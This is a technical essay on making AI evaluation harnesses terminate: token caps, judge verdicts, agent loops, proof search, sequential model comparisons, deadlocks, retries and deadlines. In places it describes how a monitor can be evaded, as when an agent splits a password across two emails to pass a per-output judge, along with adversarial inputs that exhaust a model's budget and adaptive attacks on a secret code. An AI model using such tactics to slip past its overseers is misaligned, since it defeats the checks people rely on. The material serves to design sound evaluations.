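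A penalty that provably ends every exact loop doesn't guarantee that the text ends, because the model can start another loop or continue without repeating itself. On another set of structured tasks, 24% to 39% of Qwen3-4B's responses, depending on the penalty, were still in the reasoning stage at 3,000 tokens, though at most two of 360 contained a loop.

### Token caps and unfinished verdicts

A *token cap* stops generation after a set number of tokens, regardless of the decoding rule or the text. It serves as fuel for the text generator. Each token takes a bounded number of operations, so a judge capped at 2,000 tokens is a total program, as long as it waits for nothing else. At 50 tokens a second, it writes for at most 40 seconds. If the judge runs on someone else's server, the request can still wait in a queue, so the harness also needs a timeout.

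A capped judge always returns some text, but not always a verdict. Suppose that the prompt asks for an explanation followed by PASS or FAIL, and the cap cuts off this reply about `digit_sum`:

> The function is correct for 482 and for 0. I would give it a PASS if

If a judge model's reply is cut off at the output cap, a scorer that searches for the word PASS can record a pass that the judge never gave. The scorer should first check why generation stopped, which most model software reports, and then accept a verdict only in the required place. With many reasoning models, the cap also covers hidden reasoning, so the visible reply may be empty.

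A low limit on output length can invalidate a comparison. Lazaridis and colleagues left the knowledge test MMLU out of their evaluation because its standard setup allows only a short output. The Gemma models begin with prose, so the limit cut them off before they gave an answer.

The prompt can reduce the number of missing verdicts:

| Design | Is there always a verdict? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | no | some replies give no mark |
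| Verdict, then explanation | nearly always | the explanation can't improve the verdict |
| Only PASS or FAIL allowed, as a single token | yes, after one pass | no written reasoning |
| Capped explanation, then a forced choice between PASS and FAIL | yes | the verdict may rest on unfinished reasoning |

In the last two designs, the software removes all tokens except those for the verdict from the candidates, so producing the verdict takes a single pass with a fixed amount of computation. A forced verdict is still evidence about the submission, but it may be worse than one the judge reached by itself. The harness should flag forced verdicts so that the developer can compare a sample of them with human grades. Restricting the output to valid JSON does not guarantee that generation halts, because a JSON list can repeat a valid record forever. The restriction works if the permitted format has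 a maximum length.

Retrying helps only if the next attempt is likely to differ. Greedy decoding will normally produce the same text again. Sampling can produce different text, but loops cluster on particular prompts. One Gemma model looped in 7 of 8 attempts at the constellation list, and at that rate, three attempts would all loop 67% of the time. If every attempt had a 5% chance of looping regardless of the prompt, three attempts would all loop about 1 time in 8,000.

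Missing verdicts are therefore not a random sample, and leaving them out would bias the score in the same way as leaving out other cut-offs. A submission may even cause a missing verdict, because the judge reads text that the tested model wrote. Zhang and colleagues cite several attacks in which specially written inputs keep a reasoning model looping until its budget runs out. No submission should therefore gain from a missing verdict.

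### A halting model inside a loop

An agent calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools between calls:

```python
def run_agent(task):
    history = [task]
    while True:
        action = model(history)
        if action == "finish":
            return history
        history.append(action)
        history.append(use_tool(action))
```

A token cap makes every call to `model` halt, and timeouts do the same for `use_tool`. The `while` loop still has no bound, because only the model's output can end it. Melo and colleagues point out that, in general, a model's guarantee of halting doesn't extend to an agent that calls the model in a loop.

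No general method can restore the guarantee by inspecting the agent. Suppose the agent decodes greedily and has a file of unlimited size. It is told to simulate a program M one step per turn, keeping M's memory in the file, and to finish when M halts. If the model follows these instructions correctly, the agent finishes if and only if M halts. A method that could decide whether any given agent finishes would therefore solve the halting problem, even though every turn is short.

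Under pure sampling, an agent can be shown to finish with probability one, but the bound on its mean number of turns is too large to be useful. If every token always has a probability of at least one in a million, a five-token "finish" command has a probability of at least 10^−30 on every turn, which guarantees only that the mean is at most 10^30 turns.

Agents can also repeat actions, such as running a failing command. The survival product applies here too, with *p*ₖ as the chance that the agent tries something else after *k* failures. The product is harder to calculate than for text because each tool result may differ slightly, for instance in its timestamp, so the history is not known in advance.

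Some methods add loops on purpose. Melo and colleagues describe s1, a reasoning model whose software can suppress the token that ends its reasoning and add the word "Wait" to make it continue. This can improve the answer, but the end token no longer reliably stops the reasoning, so halting depends on how many times the software is allowed to do this.

Melo and colleagues propose that an agent must reach a final state after a limited number of steps. The simplest version is a counter, like the turn limits that harnesses already use. Another version builds the counter into the model, which gives only a fixed final output once the count runs out. In their example, a model in its final state answers every further "Wait" with another end token. But the surrounding program never halts if it keeps adding "Wait", and a harness waiting for it will hang, so the counter has to end the outermost loop.

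Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system an objective in which the penalty for time eventually exceeds any reward. With a maximum reward of 100 and a penalty of e^(0.1*t*) after *t* steps, the total is negative from step 47 onwards. A system that maximized this objective would stop before then, provided that stopping work also stopped the penalty from growing. But training on an objective doesn't ensure that a network pursues it, as they explain earlier in the paper. A rising penalty may encourage an agent to finish, but it doesn't force the agent to stop as an external counter does.

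### Does halting make alignment decidable?

Melo and colleagues want systems that halt because they hope to verify them. They assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A system is *aligned* with the judge if the judge returns true for the system's output on every possible input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. They claim that if a system is guaranteed to halt, its alignment and other properties of its behaviour become decidable.

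This is correct if the number of possible inputs is finite and the judge halts too. For inputs of *L* bits, a program can run the system on all 2^*L* of them and run the judge on each output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is intractable in general. They give 2^80 inputs as an example of a tractable number, which is optimistic. Checking that many at a billion a second would take 38 million years, and 80 bits is only ten characters of plain text. A request of 100 characters has 2^800 possible values, a number with 241 digits. They also suggest checking whole regions of inputs on which the network behaves like a simple linear function. This can reduce the work, but the number of regions may be enormous.

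The claim is false without a limit on input length. The function *f* from the discussion of total languages is a counterexample. It halts on every input, but it returns 0 for some input exactly when a program M halts. If the judge rejects only 0, *f* is aligned exactly when M never halts. Deciding alignment for all halting systems would therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

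Their proposal to filter outputs is more practical, because it never has to answer a question about all inputs:

```python
def filtered(request):
    answer = model(request)
    if judge(request, answer) == "approve":
        return answer
    return REFUSAL
```

If the model and the judge both halt, so does this program. If the judge would also approve the refusal for every request, the program returns only responses the judge approves. This holds for any model that halts, including one that nobody understands. If a capped judge model gives no verdict, the program does not count that as approval and refuses.

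The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A filter that refuses every request would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. If the judge is a language model that samples its verdicts, "approved" means only that it approved the answer on that run.

For an agent, checking each output separately may not be enough. An agent could send the first half of a password in one email and the second half in another, and a judge that sees one email at a time would approve both. The judge would also need to see the history, which grows with every turn, so the amount it reads needs a limit too.

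## Searches with no natural end

Melo and colleagues propose checking a model on every possible input, which is a search for one bad input. The search ends if it finds one, but runs forever if none exists and inputs can have any length. Evaluations can also search without end for a proof, a failing prompt or a difference between two models.

A yes-or-no question is *semi-decidable* if some program halts and answers "yes" whenever the answer is yes, and otherwise either answers "no" or runs forever. For example, a program can search for an answer that a scorer gives zero by trying all possible answers, shortest first. If such an answer exists, the program will find it and halt. If not, the program will run forever, and an observer who has seen no result yet can't tell which case applies. The search can at least confirm a "yes", whereas a monitor for the rule that every request is eventually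 answered can never reach a verdict, whether or not the rule holds.

### Finite but too long: verifying a neural network

Some searches seem endless but are finite. Suppose a developer wants to know whether any small change to an image would make a network classify it differently. The image has 784 pixels with 256 grey levels, and each pixel may change by up to eight levels. There are at most 17^784 images to try, a number with 965 digits. The question is decidable, although no computer could finish trying every image.

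Verification tools check a whole region of images at once. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once a tool fixes which of the two applies to each unit, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can solve that case exactly. With 300 units there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. *Branch and bound* avoids checking most of them. The tool calculates a range that must contain the network's output for every image in the region. If the range is enough to answer the question, the tool stops. Otherwise it splits the region, for instance by whether one unit's input is positive, and repeats the process on each part.

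Even so, these tools often need a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of an annual contest between them. Every problem has its own timeout, and the timeouts in one benchmark can total at most six hours, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. As in SV-COMP, a tool therefore scores best by answering only when its answer is almost certainly correct.

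A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers check the report by running the network on that input. They can't check a claim that a property holds in this way, so they detect a false one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Rounding complicates the check on counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that disagreed.

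### Why proof search has no safe limit

Some benchmarks test whether a model can prove theorems in Lean. In principle, a program can prove them without a model by listing all possible texts, shortest first, and passing each one to a proof checker. The program will find a proof if one exists and otherwise run forever.

A developer might hope to calculate a maximum proof length from each statement and stop there. No program can calculate a limit that works for every theorem:

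1. Suppose a program takes any statement and returns a length *L*, such that if the statement has a proof, it has one of at most *L* characters.
2. Apply it to the statement "program M halts". If M halts, a proof exists, because the proof can list M's steps. If M never halts, no proof exists, provided that the proof system doesn't prove false statements of this kind.
3. Check every text of up to *L* characters. If one of them is a proof, M halts, and if none is, M never halts. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

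For any computable limit the developer sets on proof length, such as 2^*n* characters for a statement of *n* characters, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it. Such theorems may never appear in a benchmark, but a failed search does not show that a statement is unprovable.

Benchmarks sometimes contain false statements by mistake, so it can help to alternate between searching for a proof and searching for a disproof. This search ends if the proof system can prove or disprove the statement. But Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system with checkable proofs and enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and the search never ends on those.

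### Proof checking can also run forever

Lean's checker sometimes has to compute to check a proof, so the proof's finite length doesn't by itself guarantee that checking halts. For example, `rfl` is used to prove an equation whose two sides are equal by definition. To accept it as a proof of `2 + 2 = 4`, the checker works out both sides. The checker therefore halts on every proof only if all such computations halt.

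The simplest endless computation is a function that applies its argument to itself:

```python
def apply_to_self(f):
    return f(f)

apply_to_self(apply_to_self)
```

Each call leads to the same call again, until Python reports that calls are nested too deeply. A type system normally rules this out, because the type of `f` would have to contain itself.

*Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality* (Abel and Coquand, 2019) shows that a term can pass Lean 3.4.2's type checker even though its computation never ends. The example combines three features of Lean. A proposition may refer to all propositions, including itself. A function called `cast` turns a proof of A into a proof of B, given a proof that A and B are equal. Lean also treats all proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable, so if A and B are the same, `cast` disappears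 from the computation without the proof of equality being examined.

Their first example assumes, falsely, that all propositions are equal, which lets `cast` give a self-applying term whatever type it needs. The `cast` then disappears, and the term computes to itself. The second needs only one of Lean's default axioms, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. If a user asks Lean to compute this second term fully, the computation never ends.

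Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, a paper on a Lean checker written in Lean, adapts the second example to Lean 4. It also gives a true equation between numbers that makes the equality test run forever, so the problem is not confined to proofs about proofs. None of this lets anyone prove a false statement. Abel and Coquand note that consistency is not at stake. Lean also discards proofs when it compiles a program, so these terms do not make compiled programs loop.

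The rules of Lean have another awkward property, which Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, the slides of an earlier talk, demonstrates with a function like this one:

- *f*(*n*) = *f*(*n* + 1) if program M runs for at least *n* steps
- *f*(*n*) = 0 otherwise

Lean would normally reject this recursion because *n* grows. The example adds a false assumption, that counting upwards from zero must eventually stop, so that going from *n* to *n* + 1 counts as progress. Proofs by contradiction often use false assumptions, so the checker has to allow them. Under this assumption, *f*(0) equals 0 by definition exactly when M halts, because if M halts the function eventually reaches its second line. A checker that always halted and always recognised such equalities would solve the halting problem.

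Lean's checker recognises fewer equalities than the rules allow, so it can reject a correct proof. For example, it may accept that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, but not that *a* equals *c*. Carneiro calls this extremely rare and says that users can get round it by writing in the middle step. The test results in Lean's *Checker "official"* include what appears to be such a case, where version 4.35.0 accepts two equalities but rejects the one that follows from them. The same version checked Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, in 33.7 minutes. Two small tests show an hourglass instead of a time, which presumably marks a timeout. Their names suggest terms whose computation never reaches a usable form, as in Abel and Coquand's second example.

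The official checker has timeouts and depth limits, though Carneiro notes that some parts have none. The examples show that his own checker would not always halt without a limit, so he gave it 1,000 units of fuel, which limit how deeply certain calls can nest. This is enough for all of Mathlib. As with `count(40)`, a limit on depth gives no useful time bound, so a harness that accepts Lean proofs from a model needs its own timeout around the checker. The harness should not accept a proof that the checker can't finish checking, since a submission could include one of these terms.

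Other proof assistants avoid the examples by restricting what users can do with interchangeable proofs. Abel and Coquand report that Agda and Coq have a class of propositions whose proofs are interchangeable, but a proof of equality in that class cannot convert ordinary data from one type to another. Researchers have proved that checking always halts for one version of this design, in which propositions cannot refer to all propositions.

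### What an empty search for failures supports

Testers also search for inputs that make a model fail, such as a prompt that gets it to reveal a password. A cap on prompt length makes this search finite but still far too long to complete, so testers stop after *N* tries. If they find no failures, the conclusions they can draw depend on how they chose the inputs.

Suppose evaluators draw *N* inputs independently from a fixed distribution, such as a random sample of users' requests, and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. At *p* = 3/*N*, that chance is about e^−3, or 5%. It is smaller for any higher failure rate, so statisticians call 3/*N* a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

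| Independent tries without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The limit rises if its assumptions fail. If the scorer detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*N*. If testers make 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, and prompts from the same template always pass or fail together, they have only 20 independent draws and the limit is 14%. If 20 of 1,000 runs are cut off before a verdict and the other 980 pass, counting those 20 as failures raises the limit from 0.3% to about 2.9%.

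The limit also applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. Suppose a model fails on every request in a language that one user in 1,000 writes in. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none in that language. The test would then find no failures, and the limit of 0.3% would be correct for users as a whole but not for those who write in that language.

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a model reveals its password only if the prompt contains a certain six-digit code. A thousand random guesses find the code about 0.1% of the time. But if the model's replies show whether each digit is right, an attacker can find the code one digit at a time in at most 60 tries. Therefore, a random search that finds nothing puts no upper bound on how often an attacker who adapts to the replies will succeed.

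Testers can still apply the 3/*N* rule to whole attacks. They choose *N* forbidden requests at random and run the same adaptive attack on each, with a fixed budget and a fresh start. If no attack succeeds, 3/*N* is an upper limit on the success rate of that attack, at that budget, on requests of that kind. A better attack, or the same attack with a larger budget, might still succeed every time.

### Comparing models until they differ

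A scorer can save work by adding tasks only until the difference between two models is statistically significant. The loop then exits only when it finds a difference, so it ought to run forever if the models are equally good.

When no real difference exists, a scorer that repeats an ordinary significance test until the result is significant will still exit, with a false result. At the 5% level, the chance of a false difference is 5% if the scorer checks once and about 19% if it makes ten evenly spaced checks. If it can keep checking forever, the probability is one.

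A valid sequential test keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5% over all checks combined. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) builds such a test as a betting game to measure how well models read financial charts. A simpler version compares models A and B on the tasks that only one of them passes. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win such a task. The scorer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets 40% of the current stake on A each time, so the stake is multiplied by 1.4 when A wins and by 0.6 when B wins. This game is fair if the models are equally good, and by a theorem of Jean Ville, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The scorer therefore reports that A is better if the stake reaches 20.

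How long this takes depends on how often A wins:

| Share of these tasks that A wins | Best share to bet | Tasks needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 36 |
| 55% | 10% | 600 |
| 51% | 2% | 15,000 |
| 50% | none | at least 95% of runs never end |

A's share is unknown in advance, so the scorer adjusts its bets as results come in, which takes somewhat more tasks. With a suitable adjustment rule, the test has *power one*, meaning that it halts with probability one if A is better by any amount. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins described tests of this kind in the 1960s. To detect a difference in either direction, the scorer keeps a second stake on B and raises both targets to 40.

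*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses bets to build a *confidence sequence* for a model's average score. The scorer recalculates this interval after every question, and the chance that it *ever* misses the true value is at most 5%. A confidence sequence for the difference between two models explains the last row of the table. The scorer stops when the interval excludes zero. If the true difference is zero, excluding zero means missing the true value, which happens in at most 5% of runs, so at least 95% never stop. Choosing better questions can't change this, because it follows from the guarantee. The paper uses earlier models' results to pick informative questions, which can narrow the interval sooner, but on some datasets picking questions at random worked better.

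If a comparison of models runs each task in a fixed benchmark once, it eventually runs out of tasks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that distinguishing models that perform similarly may take almost all of the tasks. The comparison has no natural end if the harness generates new tasks on demand or samples new answers to old ones.

A valid sequential test remains valid when the number of tasks is capped. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* explains that the limit on false differences holds whatever the reason for stopping, even if "the budget ran out". The cap only makes the test more likely to miss a real difference.

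Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not the models differ. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents software that does this with Bayesian statistics, which combine the results with a starting estimate called a prior. For a simple pass rate, such a rule must stop within a fixed number of tasks. If the prior treats all pass rates as equally likely, the standard deviation of the estimate after *n* tasks is at most 1/(2√(*n* + 3)). A scorer that stops when the standard deviation falls to one percentage point therefore needs at most 2,497 tasks, whatever the results.

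The paper defends repeated checks by arguing that a Bayesian estimate depends only on the data and the prior, not on why the scorer stopped. But this doesn't limit how often the scorer will report a false difference, so a developer who needs such a limit should use a confidence sequence. The Bayesian method also assumes that the tasks come from a well-defined population and that the model behaves consistently throughout. Choosing tasks based on earlier results can break these assumptions, as can a provider's update to the model during the run.

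A developer can also decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, say those below two percentage points. The scorer then stops when the interval either excludes zero or lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. Once the interval is narrower than two points, at least one of these conditions must hold, so the loop ends if the interval keeps shrinking. The scorer reports either which model is better or that they differ by less than two points.

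### Getting a result anyway

Interleaving prevents one endless case from blocking a search. Suppose a harness looks for an input on which a submission returns a wrong answer, and the submission loops forever on some other inputs. If the harness tests inputs one at a time, it may get stuck before it reaches the wrong answer. It can avoid this by working in rounds, running each of the first *r* inputs for *r* steps in round *r*. If the 40th input produces a wrong answer after 500 steps, the harness finds it by round 500, after at most 42 million steps in total. The same schedule works when searching for proofs of a set of statements, so that one unprovable statement doesn't block the rest.

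Restarts help when a search involves chance. Suppose that a model's attempt at a proof succeeds within a minute half the time and otherwise goes on forever. A single attempt may never end, but restarting after each minute gives a proof within two minutes on average. If the developer doesn't know the right limit and doubles it after every failure, the average total time in this example is infinite, because beyond the first minute each further attempt is half as likely to be needed but has a limit twice as long. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proposed a schedule that keeps returning to short attempts, with limits of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Its average time is longer than that of the best fixed limit by at most a logarithmic factor.

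A *best-so-far algorithm*, also called an anytime algorithm, has an answer available whenever it is stopped. For example, a search for harmful replies can rate each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 100 and keep the prompt that produced the highest rating. If the highest rating is 62 when the budget runs out, the tester knows that the worst case is at least 62. The program has to save each new best result outside the search process, or a forced stop will lose it.

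Branch and bound can give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst case, even if the search is cut off early. An image's margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong classification. At the cut-off, the lowest margin found might be 0.8, while the tool has proved that no image in the region has a margin below −0.3. The smallest margin must then lie between −0.3 and 0.8, so the network might still misclassify an image in the region. With more time, the tool might find an image with a negative margin, or raise the lower bound above zero, which would prove that the network classifies every image in the region correctly.

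A report on any of these searches should give the budget and the method along with the empty result:

| Search | Misleading report | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem | "Not provable" | "This prover found no proof in ten hours" |
| Failure on random prompts | "The model does not fail" | "No failures in 1,000 independent user requests (95% upper limit 0.3%)" |
| Failure under attack | "The model resists attack" | "This attack found no failure in 10,000 queries" |
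| Difference between two models | "The models are equally good" | "No difference established after 2,000 tasks (95% interval −1.5 to +2.5 points)" |
| Violation by a neural network | "The network is robust" | "Undecided after 3.6 minutes (smallest margin between −0.3 and 0.8)" |

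## Bounding the running time of a whole evaluation

An evaluation may never finish even if every search, test run and judge reply in it has a budget, because it also spends time waiting. A wait can last forever even if no program involved contains an endless loop.

### How halting parts can hang together

This harness code runs a submission and then reads what it printed:

```python
p = Popen(["python", "solution.py"], stdout=PIPE)
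p.wait()
output = p.stdout.read()
```

Suppose `solution.py` prints 100,000 characters and exits. On Linux, the pipe that carries its output to the harness normally holds 65,536 bytes. Once the pipe is full, the submission waits for the harness to read from it. If the harness reads nothing until the submission exits, each waits for the other forever, which is called a *deadlock*. Python's `communicate()` method avoids this deadlock by reading while the submission runs.

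Locks can cause the same problem. A lock lets only one worker at a time use something shared, such as a file. If one worker holds the lock on the results file and waits for the lock on the sandbox list, while another holds the sandbox lock and waits for the results lock, neither can continue. This happens only when both workers reach that code at about the same time, so testing may miss it. The usual fix is to number the locks and have every worker take them in increasing order. Workers could then wait for each other in a circle only if one of them held a lock while waiting for a lower-numbered one, which the rule forbids.

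A pool of workers can also deadlock. Suppose ten workers run the samples, and each sample puts its judge call in the same pool's queue and waits for the result. If ten samples reach this point together, all ten workers are waiting for judge calls that no worker is free to start. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, warns that servers that call each other can deadlock in the same way, and advises against cycles in communication paths. A separate pool for judge calls removes the cycle, as long as judge calls never wait for samples.

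A network call can hang even without a circular wait. If the judge's server loses power, the client may receive nothing more. gRPC, a widely used system for calling functions on other machines, sets no time limit by default, and gRPC's *Deadlines* says a client may therefore wait "effectively forever". Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends a timeout on every remote call, and generally on calls between processes on the same machine. It also warns that some timeouts do not cover looking up the server's address or setting up an encrypted connection, so a judge call with a 240-second timeout of that kind could hang before the timer starts.

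### Retries inside libraries

The evaluator's code may call the judge only once while an underlying library repeats the call without limit. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* explains that Inspect by default retries a model call indefinitely after a recoverable error. The first wait is 3 seconds, the tenth is about 25 minutes, and every later one is 30 minutes. gRPC's *Retry* notes that even with no retries configured, gRPC may repeat a call any number of times if the call never leaves the client.

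Limited retries can also take a very long time, because nested retries multiply. Google calculates that if three layers of software each make up to four attempts, one request at the top can cause 64 at the bottom. If a developer sets Inspect's limit to ten retries, Inspect can make 11 attempts. According to UK AISI, the `openai` and `anthropic` packages retry twice by themselves, so each attempt can send three requests, for a total of 33. Inspect's default HTTP settings allow ten minutes for each request, or 5.5 hours in total, and the waits between Inspect's attempts add 51 minutes, so a single judge call could take more than six hours.

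High retry counts are common in ordinary code. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, found 113 retry settings in 23 Python projects. Of the 73 that stated a count, 32 allowed more than five retries, and no project coordinated its retries with those of the services it called. The sample is small, and one project supplied a fifth of the settings. In their simulation of a chain of five services with failures in three, allowing three retries at each service lowered the success rate from 55.4% to 41.5%, because retries competed with new requests for queue space. Even retries that stay within a time bound can therefore leave more samples unscored.

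### Rules for combining bounds

If every part has a time bound, a few rules give a bound for the whole:

| Structure | Bound |
|---|---|
| A, then B | *a* + *b* |
| Either A or B | the larger of *a* and *b* |
| A loop of at most *n* passes through A | *n* × *a* |
| A with *r* retries and total waits of *w* | (*r* + 1) × *a* + *w* |
| A and B at the same time, then wait for both | the larger of *a* and *b* |
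| *n* samples on *m* workers, each sample at most *a* | *n*/*m*, rounded up, × *a* |

The last rule assumes that a free worker takes the next sample immediately. While samples remain in the queue, every worker is busy and finishes at least one sample in each period of length *a*, so *m* workers finish at least *m* samples per period.

The rules apply as follows to an evaluation that parses each answer, runs the tests and then calls a judge. The test run has 180 seconds, plus 5 for killing it, and one retry. The judge call has 240 seconds and two retries, with a wait of 10 seconds before the first retry and 20 before the second.

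| Part | Calculation | Takes at most |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | – | negligible time |
| Test run | 2 × 185 | 370 seconds |
| Judge call | 3 × 240 + 30 | 750 seconds |
| One sample | 370 + 750 | 1,120 seconds |
| 200 samples on 10 workers | 20 × 1,120 | 22,400 seconds, about 6.2 hours |

This is a worst case, in which every attempt at every sample uses all its time. Suppose instead that 190 samples take 60 seconds each and ten take the full 1,120, for a total of 22,600 seconds of work. No worker is idle until the queue is empty, so the last sample to finish starts no later than the time ten workers would need to complete all the others. If that sample is a slow one, it starts within 2,148 seconds and ends within 3,268, or about 54 minutes. Ronald Graham proved this kind of bound in the 1960s. The bound fails if the harness gives each worker a fixed list of 20 samples, because one worker might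 get all ten slow ones and need 3.3 hours.

### What the 6.2 hours assume

The calculation holds only if ten workers run throughout. By default, Inspect matches the number of samples it runs at once to the number of model connections, which starts at 20 and varies between 10 and 100 as the provider accepts or refuses requests. A bound therefore has to use the lowest number, 10.

The 6.2-hour bound also assumes that workers don't wait for each other. Suppose the judge's provider runs only five calls at once, and the 240-second timer starts when a call starts running. When a new call arrives, five calls may be running and four may be queued, so it can wait up to 240 seconds before it starts. Each attempt then takes up to 480 seconds, each sample up to 1,840 seconds, and the whole evaluation up to 10.2 hours. If the timer starts when the call joins the queue, the 6.2-hour bound still holds,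 but some calls may time out before the judge receives them.

This example relies on a queue that serves calls in order of arrival. Google lists serving the newest request first as a way to relieve an overloaded server. With that order, newer calls can keep overtaking an old one, so the old call's wait has no simple bound.

Sandbox start-up needs its own limit. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, a few containers were too demanding to start within the harness's start-up timeout. Buchanan and colleagues also list setup timeouts among the failures that can end a run before the agent produces a result. If a sandbox may take 120 seconds to start and each test run needs a new one, a sample takes up to 1,360 seconds and the evaluation up to 7.6 hours, plus the time to load the data and write the final log.

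### One retry without a limit

Now suppose the developer leaves the judge's retries at Inspect's default. The judge call no longer has a time bound, so neither does the sample, and the harness can't compute a final score until every sample has ended. If the provider returns an error immediately each time, Inspect retries the call about 56 times in the first day and then continues twice an hour. The 180-second timeout on the test run doesn't apply to the judge, and Inspect's working limit doesn't help because it excludes time spent waiting to retry.

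Either of two settings restores a bound. A clock-time limit on the sample covers everything inside it, including retries that the developer doesn't know about. Inspect's `--timeout` option limits the total time for one model call and its retries, which leaves the rest of the sample's time for other work. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, a list of command options, gives its default as no timeout. Setting only `--attempt-timeout`, which limits a single attempt, makes the harness abandon an unresponsive provider sooner, but it can then retry forever.

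### Passing on a deadline

Unlike a timeout, a *deadline* is a moment in time, such as 14:30. Deadlines are easier to combine, because all the parts of a sample can share one. This function gives the judge up to three attempts but never starts one that might end too late:

```python
def ask_judge(prompt, deadline):
    for wait in [0, 10, 20]:
        left = deadline - time.monotonic()
        if left < wait + 240:
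            return "unknown"
        time.sleep(wait)
        reply = request(prompt, timeout=240)
        if reply is not None:
            return reply
    return "unknown"
```

If the deadline is 600 seconds away and the judge never replies, the first attempt ends after 240 seconds and the second after 490. A third would end at 750, past the deadline, so the function returns "unknown" instead. This stage takes at most about 600 seconds no matter how many retries the list contains, provided that `request` enforces its timeout and does not retry internally.

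The rule in the `if` line comes from *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (Klymenko, 2026), which builds it into a layer beneath two Java libraries for calling language models. When a test server did not respond, a call took 243 seconds with one library's default settings and 181 with the other's. With the added layer, both calls ended after about 10 seconds. Most of that reduction came from shortening each attempt's timeout from 60 seconds to 3, not from the 60-second total budget.

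Klymenko's budget covers only the time until a reply begins. After that, the layer allows up to 10 seconds between pieces of the reply, so that it does not cut off a long answer that is still arriving. That suits a person reading along, but it is a weak bound for an evaluation. A judge capped at 2,000 tokens could take almost 10 seconds per token and run for about 5.6 hours.

Deadlines also have to reach other machines. In Google's example, server A has 30 seconds for a request and spends 7 before it calls server B, so it gives B 23 seconds. B spends 4 and gives server C 19. If B gave C a fixed 20 seconds regardless of how much time A had left, C could continue working on a request that A had already abandoned. Two machines' clocks may disagree, so gRPC sends the time remaining instead of the clock time of the deadline. It passes deadlines on automatically in Java and Go, but in C++ the developer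 has to turn this on. When the deadline passes, gRPC cancels the call, but the server's own code has to stop any work it started for that call.

It helps to reserve time before the final deadline for the agent to give an answer. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) runs each task in its own process with a hard timeout of 300 seconds. At 255 seconds the agent gets one last model call, without tools, to answer from the evidence it has. The hard timeout still applies if that call hangs.

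### Testing with a deliberate hang

A developer can check each bound by making the part hang on purpose. The table shows suitable tests for the pipeline, along with the kind of guarantee each part has:

| Part | Kind of guarantee | What it assumes | Hang to inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer parser | language: a total language or an automaton-based matcher | answers have a maximum length | the longest allowed answer, all digits and no full stop |
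| Retry loops | proof: a ranking function | every attempt returns and nothing resets the counter | a sandbox that never responds |
| Test run | cut-off | the timer is outside the sandbox and the kill reaches every child process | `digit_sum(-7)`, then a program that leaves a sleeping child behind |
| Judge call | cut-off | the limit covers connecting, every retry and the whole reply | a server that accepts the connection and sends nothing, then one that sends a token every nine seconds |
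| Worker pools and locks | proof: no circle of waits | no sample waits for a job in its own pool | ten samples that all call the judge at the same moment |
| Whole run | cut-off by a watchdog | the watchdog is a separate process | `digit_sum(-7)` in the harness's main thread |

Each test should check that the part being tested ends on time, that the harness records the right result, and that nothing keeps running. A log entry is not enough to show that a command stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a test of the author's own harness in which a command with a 3-second timeout was reported as timed out but ran to completion, holding up the agent for 45 seconds. In the judge's test, the fake server should record when each request arrives, as Klymenko's did. If the developer expects three requests and the server records nine, a library is retrying too.

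Waiting 6.2 hours to test a bound is impractical. Joshi recommends testing with a *fake clock*, which the test itself moves forward, and a provider that never responds. The test can then confirm within seconds that the harness stops at its deadline. A fake clock doesn't affect the operating system, so the developer should test killing processes in real time, with the limits cut to a few seconds.

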